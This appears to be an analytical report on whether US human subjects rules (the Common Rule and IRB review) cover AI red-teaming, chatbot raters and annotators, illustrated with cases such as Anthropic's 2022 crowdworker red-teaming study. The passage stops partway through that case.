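# Whether AI safety studies and red-teaming fall under human subjects regulation

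## What the Common Rule covers and whom it binds

Human subjects regulation governs research on people. In the United States, its core is the Common Rule, a policy shared by about twenty federal departments and agencies. For the studies it covers, researchers must usually submit their plans to an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that can reject them, and obtain informed consent from the people they study. The rule grew out of scandals in medicine and behavioral science. AI safety work also involves people. Companies, universities and government institutes pay them to grade a model's answers, watch them try to misuse it, or give a chatbot to half of a group and withhold it from the rest. It is often unclear whether the rule covers such work, because the same activity can plausibly be described as research, product testing or the ordinary improvement of a service.

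Suppose an AI company pays 200 people to spend some hours red-teaming its chatbot, which means trying to make it produce dangerous instructions or abusive replies. The company records what they type, how long they persist and which tricks work. Must an institutional review board (IRB) review the plan first? The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) oversees the Common Rule for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026) lists "When is IRB approval required?" as a common query, based on a staff review of the office's mail from 2020 to 2024.

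Whether the Common Rule requires a study to involve an IRB depends on four questions. Does the rule bind the institution? Is the activity research? Is anyone in it a human subject? Is the study exempt? If the answer to any of the first three is no, the rule doesn't require an IRB. Exempt studies usually don't need one either.

### Where the rule came from

OHRP's *45 CFR 46 FAQs* trace the regulations back to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, a set of standards written for judging Nazi experiments on prisoners. In the United States, the press exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972. Researchers from the US Public Health Service had left poor Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis for four decades to observe the course of the disease. The scandal led Congress to pass legislation setting up a national commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence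 (avoiding harm and weighing risks against benefits) and justice in who bears the burdens of research. HHS and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised their regulations based on these principles in 1981. According to HHS, 14 other departments and agencies adopted the core of the HHS text in 1991, which is why it is called the Common Rule. The agencies published a thorough revision in January 2017, which took effect in July 2018. It changed what researchers must tell people when asking for consent and added an exemption for harmless behavioral experiments, which is important for studies of chatbots.

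### Does the rule bind the institution?

The rule covers research that a participating agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. HHS lists 21 participating departments and agencies, including the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and the Department of Commerce. Nearly all keep a copy of the text in their own chapter of the federal regulations. The section numbers below come from the HHS copy, which is part 46 of title 45. The newest copy, in AmeriCorps' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2024), is "substantively identical" to the HHS copy.

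Coverage depends on whether federal money or federal authority is behind the particular study. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) describes the rule as applying only to institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to abide by it. That description is adequate for a university, but it is less precise than the rule's text, which ties coverage to the research rather than to the institution's overall funding. For example, selling software to the Pentagon does not bring a company's privately funded experiments under the rule.

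An institution can also commit itself to following the rule. Before a federal agency supports nonexempt research on people, the institution doing the work must give a written assurance that it will comply. Most institutions file a single federalwide assurance with OHRP, which the other agencies accept. Some have pledged more than the law requires, promising to treat all their research alike regardless of who funds it. OHRP has recently been narrowing attention to the legal minimum. It revised the assurance form in early 2026, partly to clarify that part 46 applies to nonexempt research that HHS conducts or supports, and HHS announced in its April newsletter that the new form was available. A university can still require IRB review of all its research, but that duty then comes from the university's own policy.

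The FDA has separate rules for clinical investigations of drugs and medical devices, which apply based on the product being tested, regardless of who funds the study. These rules could cover a chatbot sold to diagnose illness, but would not cover a study in which 200 people try to make a general-purpose chatbot swear. Some states also have laws that cover privately funded studies. When it is unclear whether the Common Rule covers an activity, the head of the relevant federal agency makes the final decision, which must be consistent with the Belmont Report.

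### Is it research?

Section 46.102 defines research as "a systematic investigation, including research development, testing, and evaluation" that is designed "to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Because the definition includes testing and evaluation, a company cannot avoid it by calling a study a test. Under the same section, research within a service program is still research.

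In practice, the argument is over purpose. Kacey Pratt, who then ran the IRB office at the University of California San Diego, gave researchers two examples in the slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Human Subjects Research* (Pratt, 2025). In the first, someone who builds a chatbot to help themselves learn French is probably being systematic but is not producing generalizable knowledge. In the second, someone who builds a chatbot to help anybody learn French probably is producing such knowledge, since the result applies to a broad population. This test is convenient for a busy office, but it confuses how widely the knowledge applies with how widely the product can be used. A product can be useful to everyone without contributing to knowledge. If IRBs took the example literally, nearly all commercial software development would count as research.

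Under the more natural reading, whether a project is research depends on what the investigator set out to learn. If the company with 200 attackers wants a list of holes to patch before launch, it is learning about one chatbot, but if it wants to find out which kinds of attack work on language models in general, or how people get better at them, it is seeking generalizable knowledge. Plenty of red-teaming has both aims, and the bar for a mixed project is low because it need only be designed to "contribute to" such knowledge. Publication is useful evidence of the aim, but the definition does not mention it, so a firm can do research without publishing the results, and publishing an account of a product test does not make the test research.

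The rule also lists four activities that do not count as research: journalism, oral history and similar work about specific individuals; public health surveillance; the collection of information by criminal justice agencies for criminal justice purposes; and authorized operations in support of national security. Product testing and quality improvement (measuring and changing a service to make it better) are not on the list. They fall outside the definition of research only if they do not aim to produce general knowledge, so a company or hospital that relies on either label has to be able to defend its account of what it was trying to find out.

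### Is anyone a human subject?

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) provides two ways for a living person to become a human subject. Under section 46.102(e)(1)(i), it happens when an investigator doing research obtains information about the person "through intervention or interaction with the individual" and then uses, studies or analyzes it. Under section 46.102(e)(1)(ii), no contact is necessary. It is enough that the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates "identifiable private information" about the person. (Both provisions treat blood, tissue and other biological specimens in the same way, which rarely matters for AI.)

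Intervention means a physical procedure, such as drawing blood, or a manipulation of the person or their surroundings for research purposes. Giving one group of testers a chatbot with its safeguards on and another group the same chatbot with them off would be an intervention. Interaction requires only communication or interpersonal contact between investigator and subject. Kaushik and colleagues give the example of a medical trial in which some patients get a new treatment and the others get only their usual care. The researchers don't intervene on the patients in usual care, but they interact with them by enrolling them and assigning them to a group, so those patients are subjects too. Contact counts even when the subjects are anonymous. Pratt, for example, counts an anonymous survey of students' political opinions as involving human subjects.

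When the researcher only handles data, it matters whether the information is private and identifiable. Information is private if it concerns behavior in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it will not become public. The rule's example is a medical record, and a person's conversation with a chatbot seems to qualify too. Information is identifiable if the investigator knows, or could readily work out, whose it is. What counts as identifiable changes with technology, and the rule requires the agencies to re-examine the standard at least every four years with experts in data matching and re-identification. If the identifiers really are gone, there is no human subject. Pratt, for example, puts the use of a de-identified dataset to train a bias-detecting algorithm outside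 the definition.

The company clearly has contact with the 200 attackers, since it recruits, instructs and pays them. It is harder to tell whether the information it collects is about them. A log of the prompts that broke the chatbot is, on its face, information about the chatbot. A comparison of experienced attackers with beginners is information about people, and so is a measure of how upset they were afterwards. The company's choice of what to record and analyze can therefore decide whether the attackers are human subjects. Pratt describes a similar case from farming, in which a survey asks farm workers about the farm's policy on antibiotics, and leaves open whether the survey is about the workers or the farm. Machine learning researchers disagree about where the line falls for paid workers.

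### Is the study exempt?

Exempt research is human subjects research that the rule frees from most of its requirements because it fits a listed category, generally a low-risk one. Section 46.104(d) lists eight categories, including one for school lessons and one for taste tests. Three of the eight come up often in work on AI.

The survey category covers research whose only interactions are educational tests, surveys, interviews or the observation of public behavior. At least one of three conditions must hold:

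- the investigator records the information in such a way that nobody can readily tell whose it is;
- disclosure of the answers would not reasonably expose people to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation;
- the records do identify people, and an IRB carries out a limited review of the safeguards for privacy and confidentiality.

The exemption for benign behavioral interventions allows researchers to do something to people as well as ask them questions. The subjects must be adults who agree beforehand, and the researcher must collect the information through their spoken or written responses, including data entry, or by audiovisual recording. One of the same three conditions on identity, disclosure or limited review must also hold. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting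 bad effect, and the investigator must have no reason to think the subjects will find it offensive or embarrassing. One of the rule's examples is playing an online game. Pratt places in this category a study in which adults converse with an AI and with a researcher and try to guess which is the human. The exemption doesn't cover studies that deceive subjects, unless the subjects have agreed in advance to take part knowing that the researchers may mislead them about the study's nature or purpose.

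Research on identifiable private information collected for another purpose is exempt, with no consent required, if the information is publicly available. It is also exempt if the investigator records the information without identifiers, does not contact the people concerned and does not re-identify them. A researcher who studies an archive of chatbot conversations, and whose notes contain nothing that points back to the users, may well qualify. Further provisions cover health records under privacy law and the government's own data.

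The survey category would cover a questionnaire given to the 200 attackers at the end of the session, but it does not obviously cover the attacks, which are neither a survey nor an interview. The category for benign interventions comes closer, since typing at a chatbot for an hour resembles playing an online game. Whether it applies depends on what the company asks people to draw out of the chatbot, and the testing most relevant to safety is the least likely to be exempt. If the task is to get the chatbot to reveal a harmless password, the exemption probably applies. If the task is to elicit racial abuse, sexual violence or encouragement of suicide, the investigator has good reason to expect that some testers will find it offensive, and for a tester who does it every day for a month, the intervention is not brief.

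### Who may declare a study exempt

Kaushik and colleagues write that machine learning researchers cannot declare their own work exempt because an IRB must certify the exemption, citing section 46.109(a). They add that a researcher who skips this step at an institution bound by the rule would put the institution in violation of its regulatory obligations, even if the study would have qualified for exemption.

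The section they cite does not support so broad a claim. It gives the IRB authority over research that the rule covers, "including exempt research activities" for which limited IRB review is a condition of the exemption, and it lists those activities by paragraph number. They are surveys and benign interventions with identifiable records, and two categories for the storage and reuse of data under broad advance consent. The list does not include the two conditions that Kaushik and colleagues quote, that the records do not identify subjects or that disclosure would not harm them. Section 46.109(a) therefore does not require an IRB to certify anything about a study that meets either condition.

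According to OHRP's published answers, hosted by HHS, the regulations "do not specify who at an institution may determine that research is ...", and they do not require anyone other than the investigator to take part in the decision. They do require the decision to be correct, so that nonexempt research reaches an IRB. OHRP nevertheless recommends against letting investigators decide alone, because of the conflict of interest. It describes a compromise in which the researcher fills in a checklist or web form with yes-or-no questions, files it, and starts work at once. HHS keeps final authority over the studies it conducts or supports. The answers are old and still cite section 46.101(b), where the exemptions were before the 2018 revision, but the current text doesn't name a decision-maker either.

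Kaushik and colleagues are right about the practice of many universities, though. Under the policy on the University of Illinois' *RGD* page on exempt research, the IRB makes the determination and the individual investigator may not. The University of Nevada, Reno's *566. Exempt Review and Approval* bars a determination made solely by the researcher or by anyone with a conflict of interest. A professor at either university who declares her own study exempt breaks her employer's rule, but she breaks the federal rule only if the study is not exempt or if its exemption requires limited review.

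### What an IRB checks

If a study is covered by the rule and not exempt, the IRB can approve the plan, require changes or reject it. It can later suspend or end a study that departs from the approved terms or causes unexpected serious harm. The institution's officials may stop a study the IRB has approved, but they may not approve one it has not. An IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review except to supply information.

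Under section 46.111, the board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits and the importance of the knowledge, and that the selection of subjects is fair. It also looks at consent and, where appropriate, privacy and the monitoring of data for safety. The section says the board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge among the risks of the research, which has odd consequences for AI safety. An IRB looking at the 200 attackers would ask whether the work might distress them or a leak of their transcripts might embarrass them, but not whether the attacks they discover could help a terrorist.

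A study gets more scrutiny if it exceeds minimal risk. Risk is minimal when the probability and magnitude of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations and tests. A minimal-risk study of a listed type can go through expedited review, in which the chair or one experienced member acts for the board. That reviewer can approve the study, but only the full board can reject it. Two boards could easily disagree about whether reading AI-generated descriptions of torture for several hours is an ordinary part of daily life.

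Finally, the Common Rule requires informed consent. The researcher must tell people that the work is research, what it is for, how long it will take, what will happen, what the foreseeable risks and benefits are, how confidential the records will be and whom to contact with questions. The explanation must begin with the key information and use language the person can understand. The researcher must also tell people that taking part is voluntary and that they can stop at any time without penalty or loss of benefits to which they are otherwise entitled. Researchers may not ask them to sign away legal rights. They must seek consent in circumstances that minimize coercion and undue influence, which takes some care when the subject is a contractor whose next contract depends on the investigator. In some circumstances, the rule allows an IRB to waive or alter these requirements.

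### The 200 attackers, three times

A privately funded company that runs the exercise on its own product with its own money is outside the Common Rule, so the other three questions don't arise. Even if the exercise were clearly research, the testers were human subjects and the content were vile, no federal rule of this kind would require an IRB to review it. The company may still ask for a review, and a state law, a contract or a university partner with its own review duties may require one.

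If the same company runs the same exercise under a National Science Foundation grant, the rule applies to any human subjects research in it. A grant to learn how attacks on language models succeed very likely funds research. If the company studies only the chatbot's failures, it can argue that it has no human subjects, but it would be wise to check with the agency, which makes the final decision. If it also studies the attackers, it has human subjects and needs either an exemption or approval from an IRB. It may qualify for an exemption if the content is mild and the attackers can't be identified from the records, and exempt research doesn't require an assurance. If the content is abusive, the research probably won't qualify, and the company must then file an assurance, obtain IRB approval (an outside IRB can review the work under a written agreement) and certify that approval to the agency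 before the work begins.

The source of funding matters less at a university than the federal rule alone would suggest. If a federal agency pays, the analysis is the same as for the company with the grant. If a private donor pays, the funding does not bring the study under the federal rule, but most American universities require their staff to submit research on people regardless of who pays for it. A researcher there should expect to send the plan to the IRB office even when she is confident that it is exempt, and to wait for an answer before recruiting anyone. The same 200 people doing the same unpleasant work may therefore have IRB oversight at a university but not at a company.

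### The rule and its overseers in late 2026

The rule is still in force. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's continuously updated online edition, showed part 46 in place with all its subparts in July 2026. But HHS terminated the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), effective March 31, 2025. This panel of outside experts had advised HHS since 2003. Its recommendations were never binding, but the committee used them to work out hard questions of interpretation. *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* (Bourque and Hesse, 2025) notes that its recent work included advice on artificial intelligence.

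OHRP still operates, but with far fewer staff. HHS dismissed its director, Molly Klote, effective July 18, 2025, after six months in the post, according to *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025). The advocacy group Public Citizen says the office has about 10 staff, compared with about 40 when fully staffed. It still publishes guidance, registers IRBs and takes incident reports. According to HHS, OHRP's compliance division evaluates written allegations at its discretion, asks the institution to investigate itself and report back, and then decides what action to take. This process relied heavily on institutions' good faith even when the office was fully staffed. Before the cuts, the office had begun to take an interest in AI, and a Google DeepMind research scientist spoke at its workshop *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with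 AI* (OHRP, 2024).

HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a planned revision of the Common Rule that would clarify terms, widen the exemptions for certain low-risk research and ease the review of trivial changes to a study plan. APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), a digest by an association of public universities, lists the plan at the proposed-rule stage. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, attacked the plan on September 20, before any text had appeared, arguing that it would benefit private industry at the expense of vulnerable people, and objecting in particular to the intention to redefine "undue influence". The worry about vulnerable people is reasonable, though hard to assess without a draft. The charge about industry is weaker for AI companies, because a firm that pays for its own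 red-teaming is already outside the Common Rule and would gain nothing from wider exemptions. The exemptions would matter to universities and to firms with federal grants.

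## Raters and annotators: data from workers or about them

AI developers depend on raters, who read a chatbot's replies and mark them as safe or unsafe, or pick the better of two. Many raters are crowdworkers, who take small paid jobs through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. When a university that follows the Common Rule hires them for a study, the work is plainly research involving contact with people. Whether the researchers obtain information about the raters is still disputed, because a "toxic" label on a reply looks like information about the reply.

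People who seem to disagree about whether raters are human subjects are sometimes discussing different parts of the definition. One part depends on contact with the person, and the other depends on identifiable private information. In the text of the rule, the phrase "about whom" comes before both parts.

### The worker as source and the worker as topic

Kaushik and colleagues focus mainly on the contact limb, and their test distinguishes between data that comes from a worker and data about that worker. Someone who marks the nouns in a sentence provides data about the sentence. If the researchers then study how often she errs, how quickly she works or whether her opinions affect her answers, the same marks become data about her. The distinction depends on which information goes into the analysis. Researchers also hold payment details, which are about the worker, but no finding rests on them.

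People can be subjects even if the research doesn't aim to learn about any particular person. A team that measures patients' blood pressure to see whether a drug works in general still has information about each patient, so the patients are subjects.

Kaushik and colleagues set out the contact limb as a grid, with an example in each cell:

| How the researcher gets the information | Studied or analyzed | Used |
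|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A randomized study of which crowdsourcing methods work better | Training a model on data from a task turned into a game |
| Interaction | Analyzing a survey run on Mechanical Turk | Training a model on labels from crowdworkers |

Medical trials typically involve an intervention followed by analysis, but the rule's wording also covers an interaction followed only by use of the information. This is the weakest combination the wording allows, and it is routine in machine learning.

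Their clear cases are studies of the workers' own behavior. In a 2021 experiment that Kaushik also led, one group of crowdworkers read passages and wrote five questions about each, at 15 cents a question. Another group saw the same passages but had to write questions that an existing AI model would get wrong, and earned a further 15 cents for each success. The researchers compared the two sets of questions to learn how the setup changed what people wrote. The workers were subjects because the researchers were studying their performance. The same goes for a study of how deception varied with age and gender, in which crowdworkers each wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies.

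The reasoning about the bonus experiment also applies to red-teaming. A university that compares two ways of instructing or paying red-teamers is studying the red-teamers, even if its only goal is a better collection of attacks.

At least one university board may see even these cases differently. According to the ethics statement in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021), New York University's IRB confirmed that building language datasets with crowdworkers, including experiments on how to collect the data, was exempt from its oversight. "Exempt" can be read in two ways here. Under the regulations, exempt studies still have human subjects, so that reading creates no conflict with Kaushik and colleagues. But if the board meant that the work had no human subjects, it put their clearest case outside the rule.

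### Workers as extra hands

It is unclear whether workers who label training data are human subjects. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the part of the definition covering contact with researchers doesn't apply to them, because they are doing some of the research team's work. On a quick reading it does apply, since the researchers interact with the workers and use what they supply.

Kaushik and his coauthors argue that when researchers and crowdworkers do the same task, either both groups are human subjects or neither is. One team hired crowdworkers to highlight the passages that justify a label, while another team did the highlighting itself. Similarly, Kaushik's group paid crowdworkers to make small edits to a text so that a different label would fit it, and a later group made such edits without hiring anyone.

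Three considerations favor "none". Researchers who label their own data are not experimenting on themselves. The labels help build a research tool and are not the evidence for the researchers' general conclusions. And if contact plus use were enough, every scientist who passed a colleague a measurement would become a human subject, which is absurd. Kaushik and colleagues anticipate the objection that labor law often treats two people differently for identical work, such as an employee and a contractor. They reply that such agreements change what a worker is entitled to, but not whether the activity is work or research.

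This argument is persuasive for marking nouns, which any competent reader could do. It is much less persuasive when the researchers need a particular kind of person. Five computer scientists can't stand in for 500 members of the public if the aim is to learn what the public finds offensive, so the premise that someone else could have done the task fails. Kaushik and colleagues themselves say that people are clearly human subjects when researchers treat them as representative of some population. Safety researchers increasingly want raters because they represent a population.

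University boards differ on whether data must be about the participants for a project to count as human subjects research. Kaushik and colleagues quote Whittier College's guidance that interviews about things, products or policies may fall outside the definition, such as asking students about cafeteria menus. Loyola University counts a project as human subjects research whenever the researcher will publish or present the data and the methods involve interacting with participants or access to identifiable private information. Whittier's version is closer to the rule's text, which contains the word "about" and doesn't mention publication.

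### One study or two

The from/about test leaves a gap when two teams divide the work. Suppose one team collects text from crowdworkers, trains a model on it and releases the dataset with anonymous codes in place of the workers' names. This team interacts with the workers but analyzes nothing about them. A second team then downloads the dataset and studies the workers' habits, without contacting the workers or being able to identify them. Each team may not need IRB review, although a single team doing all of this would.

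Kaushik and colleagues cite several groups that released language datasets with anonymized worker codes. In 2019 another group used data of this kind to show that models trained on some workers' writing did poorly on other workers' writing, and trained a model to guess which worker had written a given text. Anonymous codes give workers some protection against misuse of the data, but they don't ensure that anyone checked how the first team treated the workers, which matters more when the task is unpleasant. In another of their examples, researchers asked crowdworkers to provoke unsafe replies from a chatbot and also sorted people's offensive language into types. A later analyst could use such data to infer which workers were inclined to each kind of abuse, or good at it.

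In a second scenario, one team splits its work into two plans. It first submits a plan to collect data and analyze only what is from the workers. It then anonymizes everything and submits another plan to analyze what is about them. This version of the gap looks narrower than Kaushik and colleagues suggest. They read the contact limb as applying only when an investigator obtains and uses the information in the same study, but the definition doesn't contain the words "in the same study". On a plain reading, it also covers an investigator who gathers information by interacting with workers and analyzes it a year later. An IRB could take that view today if it knew about both plans.

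Their main remedy is to add "releases" to the contact limb, so that it covers an investigator who "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" the information. The team that collects the data would then need IRB approval if it planned to release a dataset that could answer questions about the workers, even an anonymized one. Later users would stay outside the rule unless they tried to re-identify people. For a team that splits its own work and releases nothing, they propose that IRBs review related studies together as a portfolio, an idea they take from drug development. They admit that this is awkward in machine learning, where researchers often think of their questions after they have the data. They also want OHRP to explain what "about" means, in a letter or an FAQ. For workers who are not subjects, they would rely on employment and workplace safety law.

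The one-word amendment would cover more than it seems to. If a model can tell workers apart by their writing, then researchers could use almost any dataset that groups texts by author to answer questions about those authors. That includes many of the training sets that Kaushik and colleagues want to keep away from IRBs. A team could avoid coverage by deleting the worker codes, but then nobody could use the data to study why raters disagree. Guidance would be less drastic and easier to get, because OHRP can't by itself rewrite a rule that some twenty agencies share, but it can publish an answer to a question.

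### Two broader readings

Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, apply both parts of the human-subject definition to crowdworkers and conclude that more of them qualify. On the contact part, they argue that it is hard to find a task that reveals nothing about the worker. Writing a story from photographs, naming the emotion in a message or flagging hate speech may show a person's background, mood or politics. Even for the dullest labeling, researchers automatically receive data from Mechanical Turk on how long each task took.

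Under the private-data part of the human-subject definition, Shmueli and colleagues treat a Mechanical Turk worker's ID as identifiable private information, because this permanent 14-character code is linked to an account holding the worker's name, email address and bank account number. They hold that any researcher who obtains an ID must therefore go to an IRB for an initial review. They add that a web search for an ID could sometimes turn up product reviews the worker had written on Amazon. They advise storing substitute codes that nobody can trace back.

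Shmueli and colleagues call the classification of crowdworkers a gray area in some cases and accept that some tasks may not need an IRB application. They also worry that treating every crowdworker as a human subject would put university researchers at a disadvantage to those in industry. Later writers have made this position sound more sweeping. Kaushik and colleagues describe it as suggesting that all crowdwork in machine learning is human subjects research, and *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to ethical research on language models, presents it as the claim that crowdworkers should count as human participants.

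The argument from worker IDs would make that concession nearly worthless, because researchers routinely receive the IDs with the completed work. But the argument goes too far, because usually Amazon, not the researcher, can readily match an ID to a person. Shmueli and colleagues are right in cases where a quick search for the ID turns up a name.

The federal advisory committee SACHRP considered the phrase "about whom" as it applies to the part of the human-subject definition that covers identifiable private information. Its *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) gives the example of a researcher who collects photographs from websites to characterize human faces in general. The committee replied that asking whether identifiable information is about an individual "was not the intent of the regulatory language" and would needlessly complicate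 decisions about exemptions. A researcher with identifiable private records therefore couldn't avoid the rule by saying that she was interested only in patterns.

This doesn't refute Kaushik and colleagues, because their test applies to the contact limb. SACHRP wrote that the "about whom" qualifier would still apply to research that might involve contact, such as taking laboratory samples to establish normal ranges. The two views conflict only when a team keeps ratings together with the raters' names. Under the from/about test, the raters are still helping with the research rather than serving as its subjects, while on SACHRP's view they are probably subjects if the ratings count as private. The committee's reading makes practical sense but fits the grammar poorly, since the rule puts "about whom" before both limbs. The reading was only advisory, and the committee no longer exists.

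### Ratings that train a chatbot and ratings that describe the rater

Suppose a university lab with a federal grant hires 500 people to compare pairs of chatbot replies, and trains a model to produce more of what they prefer. If the lab is testing a new training method, this is research. SACHRP would probably have considered it research even without a new method, because it compared an AI tool intended for use beyond its original data to a diagnostic device and wanted the same degree of oversight for both.

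On the from/about test, the 500 raters are not subjects, because they supply verdicts on replies, which the lab uses as training material. But a preference is more personal than a factual label. Shmueli and colleagues quote University of Washington guidance that questions about what people think of something usually do pertain to them, unlike questions of fact. By that standard, asking which reply the rater likes better yields information about the rater, while asking which reply contains an error yields information only about the replies.

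The raters' instructions are a sensible basis for deciding whether data is from workers or about them. Raters who apply a written rulebook are doing a job the researchers could do themselves, while those asked for their own preferences are closer to survey respondents, even if nobody studies them individually. When a lab collects preferences, it would be wise to ask its IRB office, though it would often get an exemption.

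Rating data are much more clearly about the workers when researchers analyze who the raters are. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. The participants gave 27,375 ratings of replies to prompts about gender, judging toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. They also reported their own gender, age, ethnicity and political orientation. Men rated the replies as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as about 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then trained separate models on the ratings of different groups.

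The ratings were thus both training data from the participants and evidence about them. Under the Common Rule, collecting evidence about the participants would make them human subjects, even if the same ratings were also used for training. Ali and colleagues obtained approval from the Technical University of Munich's review board before collecting any data, and told participants that their answers would help train future models.

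A second team can now do similar analysis without meeting any raters. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used DICES, an existing dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. For each rater, they built a small model of the private rules that person seemed to follow. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user behaved badly, even though the chatbot had replied safely. The researchers also compared groups of raters. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested something like tea for a cough. College-educated raters marked the conversation unsafe, while raters with a high school education or less marked it safe.

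These are errors, habits and opinions, so the analysis is about the raters. But Oesterling and colleagues had no contact with them, which rules out the contact limb, and the private-data limb applies only if they could readily work out who the raters were. The Common Rule probably didn't apply anyway because the work was done at Apple, but the two limbs would apply in the same way to a university team doing the same analysis with a federal grant. The example of the gap is imperfect because the DICES team treated disagreement among raters as a signal worth studying. Their original collection was therefore arguably about the raters too, and would have come under a review board if the rule bound them.

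### What authors tell the conferences

For years, most researchers who hired crowdworkers didn't mention review in their papers. Shmueli and colleagues went through 6,776 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020 and found 703 that used crowdworkers. Only 14 of the 703, about 2 percent, mentioned IRB review or exemption, and none of the 14 dated from 2015 or 2016. The other 689 studies didn't necessarily break any rule, since some may have had no human subjects and others may have had a review without reporting it, but readers could rarely tell whether a study had been reviewed or needed to be.

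NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, now has authors fill in a checklist. Question 15 covers whether the paper describes risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed those risks and whether they obtained IRB approval or an equivalent. Authors answer all three parts with a single "yes", "no" or "not applicable". According to the instructions, "not applicable" means the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects.

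Recent answers to the question are hard to compare. In *MEMARENA* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), three unpaid annotators checked an AI grader's marks on simulated conversations. The paper answered "yes" but explained that "no IRB review was sought". *VADB* (2025), a database of videos rated for their beauty, also answered "yes", but an IRB in Beijing had approved its annotation. In *Tiny but Trusted* (2026), volunteers rated a model's explanations of graphs under code names they chose themselves. Like *MEMARENA*, it had no IRB review, but it answered "no". Zhang and Ma's "yes" is defensible because the question combines several things, but this also means that the number of yeses doesn't show how often IRBs approve such work.

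The reasons authors give for not seeking IRB review often don't address the legal test. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) paid three annotators to check that reworded safety policies still meant the same thing. It marks IRB review "not applicable" because, under the institution's guidelines, "this work-for-hire annotation does not meet the threshold for IRB review". The from/about test supports that conclusion, since the researchers could have checked the wording themselves, but the "work-for-hire" label does not, because researchers commonly pay human subjects too. *Reasoning Shield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason closer to the legal test by saying that its experts "only annotated" text for safety.

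*From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) answers "no" on human subjects for the experts who rated proposed drug molecules, on the ground that the work carries no risk. Under the Common Rule, people in a low-risk study can still be subjects. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a project on how chatbots should refuse harmful requests, says in an appendix that it needed no ethics approval because it collected only annotation judgments, without sensitive information or interventions. The Common Rule requires neither, since interaction would be enough. One of the project's two annotators was included partly to represent an ordinary user, which brings that person's role slightly closer to a research subject's than a worker's would be.

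Several of these teams work in China, Singapore or Abu Dhabi, where the Common Rule would reach them only through American federal support, so their answers may be correct under local policy. The NeurIPS instructions defer to each country's and institution's requirements. But an American university should not copy all of these answers. *A$^3$Bench* (2026) answered "not applicable" because its annotators had only labeled public videos, but it also reported that another 34 people had answered multiple-choice questions about videos on an anonymous web page. If the researchers used those answers to measure how well people do on the test, the answers were about the people who gave them. Those 34 people would then be human subjects, though the study would probably be exempt because it was anonymous.

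## Red-teaming by paid workers and experts at AI companies

Unlike raters, who usually judge text that somebody else has produced, red-teamers have to draw the harmful text out of a chatbot themselves. A log of their attacks is therefore partly a record of what they thought of and how far they were willing to go. Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to attack its language models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the exercise in enough detail to examine where the line falls between product testing and research on people.

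Anthropic is a private company and the paper lists no federal funding, so the Common Rule almost certainly did not apply. It is more useful to ask how the rule would have treated the same exercise under a federal grant.

### What Anthropic asked of its attackers

Anthropic recruited 307 of the workers through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Each worker wrote a short plan and then talked to a chatbot to "make the AI behave badly". After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful" and relied on the workers' own judgment. At the end of the conversation, the workers rated their success from 0 to 4. Anthropic randomly assigned the workers to models of three sizes and four designs, without telling them which model they had.

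Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each task of five conversations. Anthropic found that they could finish at least two tasks an hour, which put their pay at or above California's minimum wage of $15. Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour. The 324 workers produced 38,961 attacks, but about 50 workers produced roughly 80 percent of them. Those 50 averaged around 600 conversations each, or about 60 hours of work at two tasks an hour.

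To protect the workers, the team read the literature on content moderation and interviewed people who had managed exposure to harmful material at large technology companies. The instructions warned workers about the kinds of content they might see, told them to choose only topics within their own risk tolerance, and suggested breaks and walks. The interviewees also advised paying for time rather than by the task, because quotas add stress. Anthropic paid a smaller group of Upwork freelancers, who later reviewed 1,000 of the conversations, for their time, but it paid the attackers on Mechanical Turk by the task.

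The paper includes a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was created. One question is whether an IRB or similar body reviewed the work. Ganguli and colleagues answer that they carried out "informal, internal ethical review processes", which meant reading the literature, consulting experts, trying the tasks in-house and adjusting the interface. They don't mention an IRB or anyone outside the project who had the power to stop it. The workers agreed to terms beforehand and knew that Anthropic might publish their conversations without their names. Another question is whether the workers could later withdraw consent. The only answer given is that they could contact the team by email or Slack, and an IRB would probably have wanted a clearer one.

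### Which records describe the attackers

Anthropic collected several kinds of data, and only some of them are about the workers:

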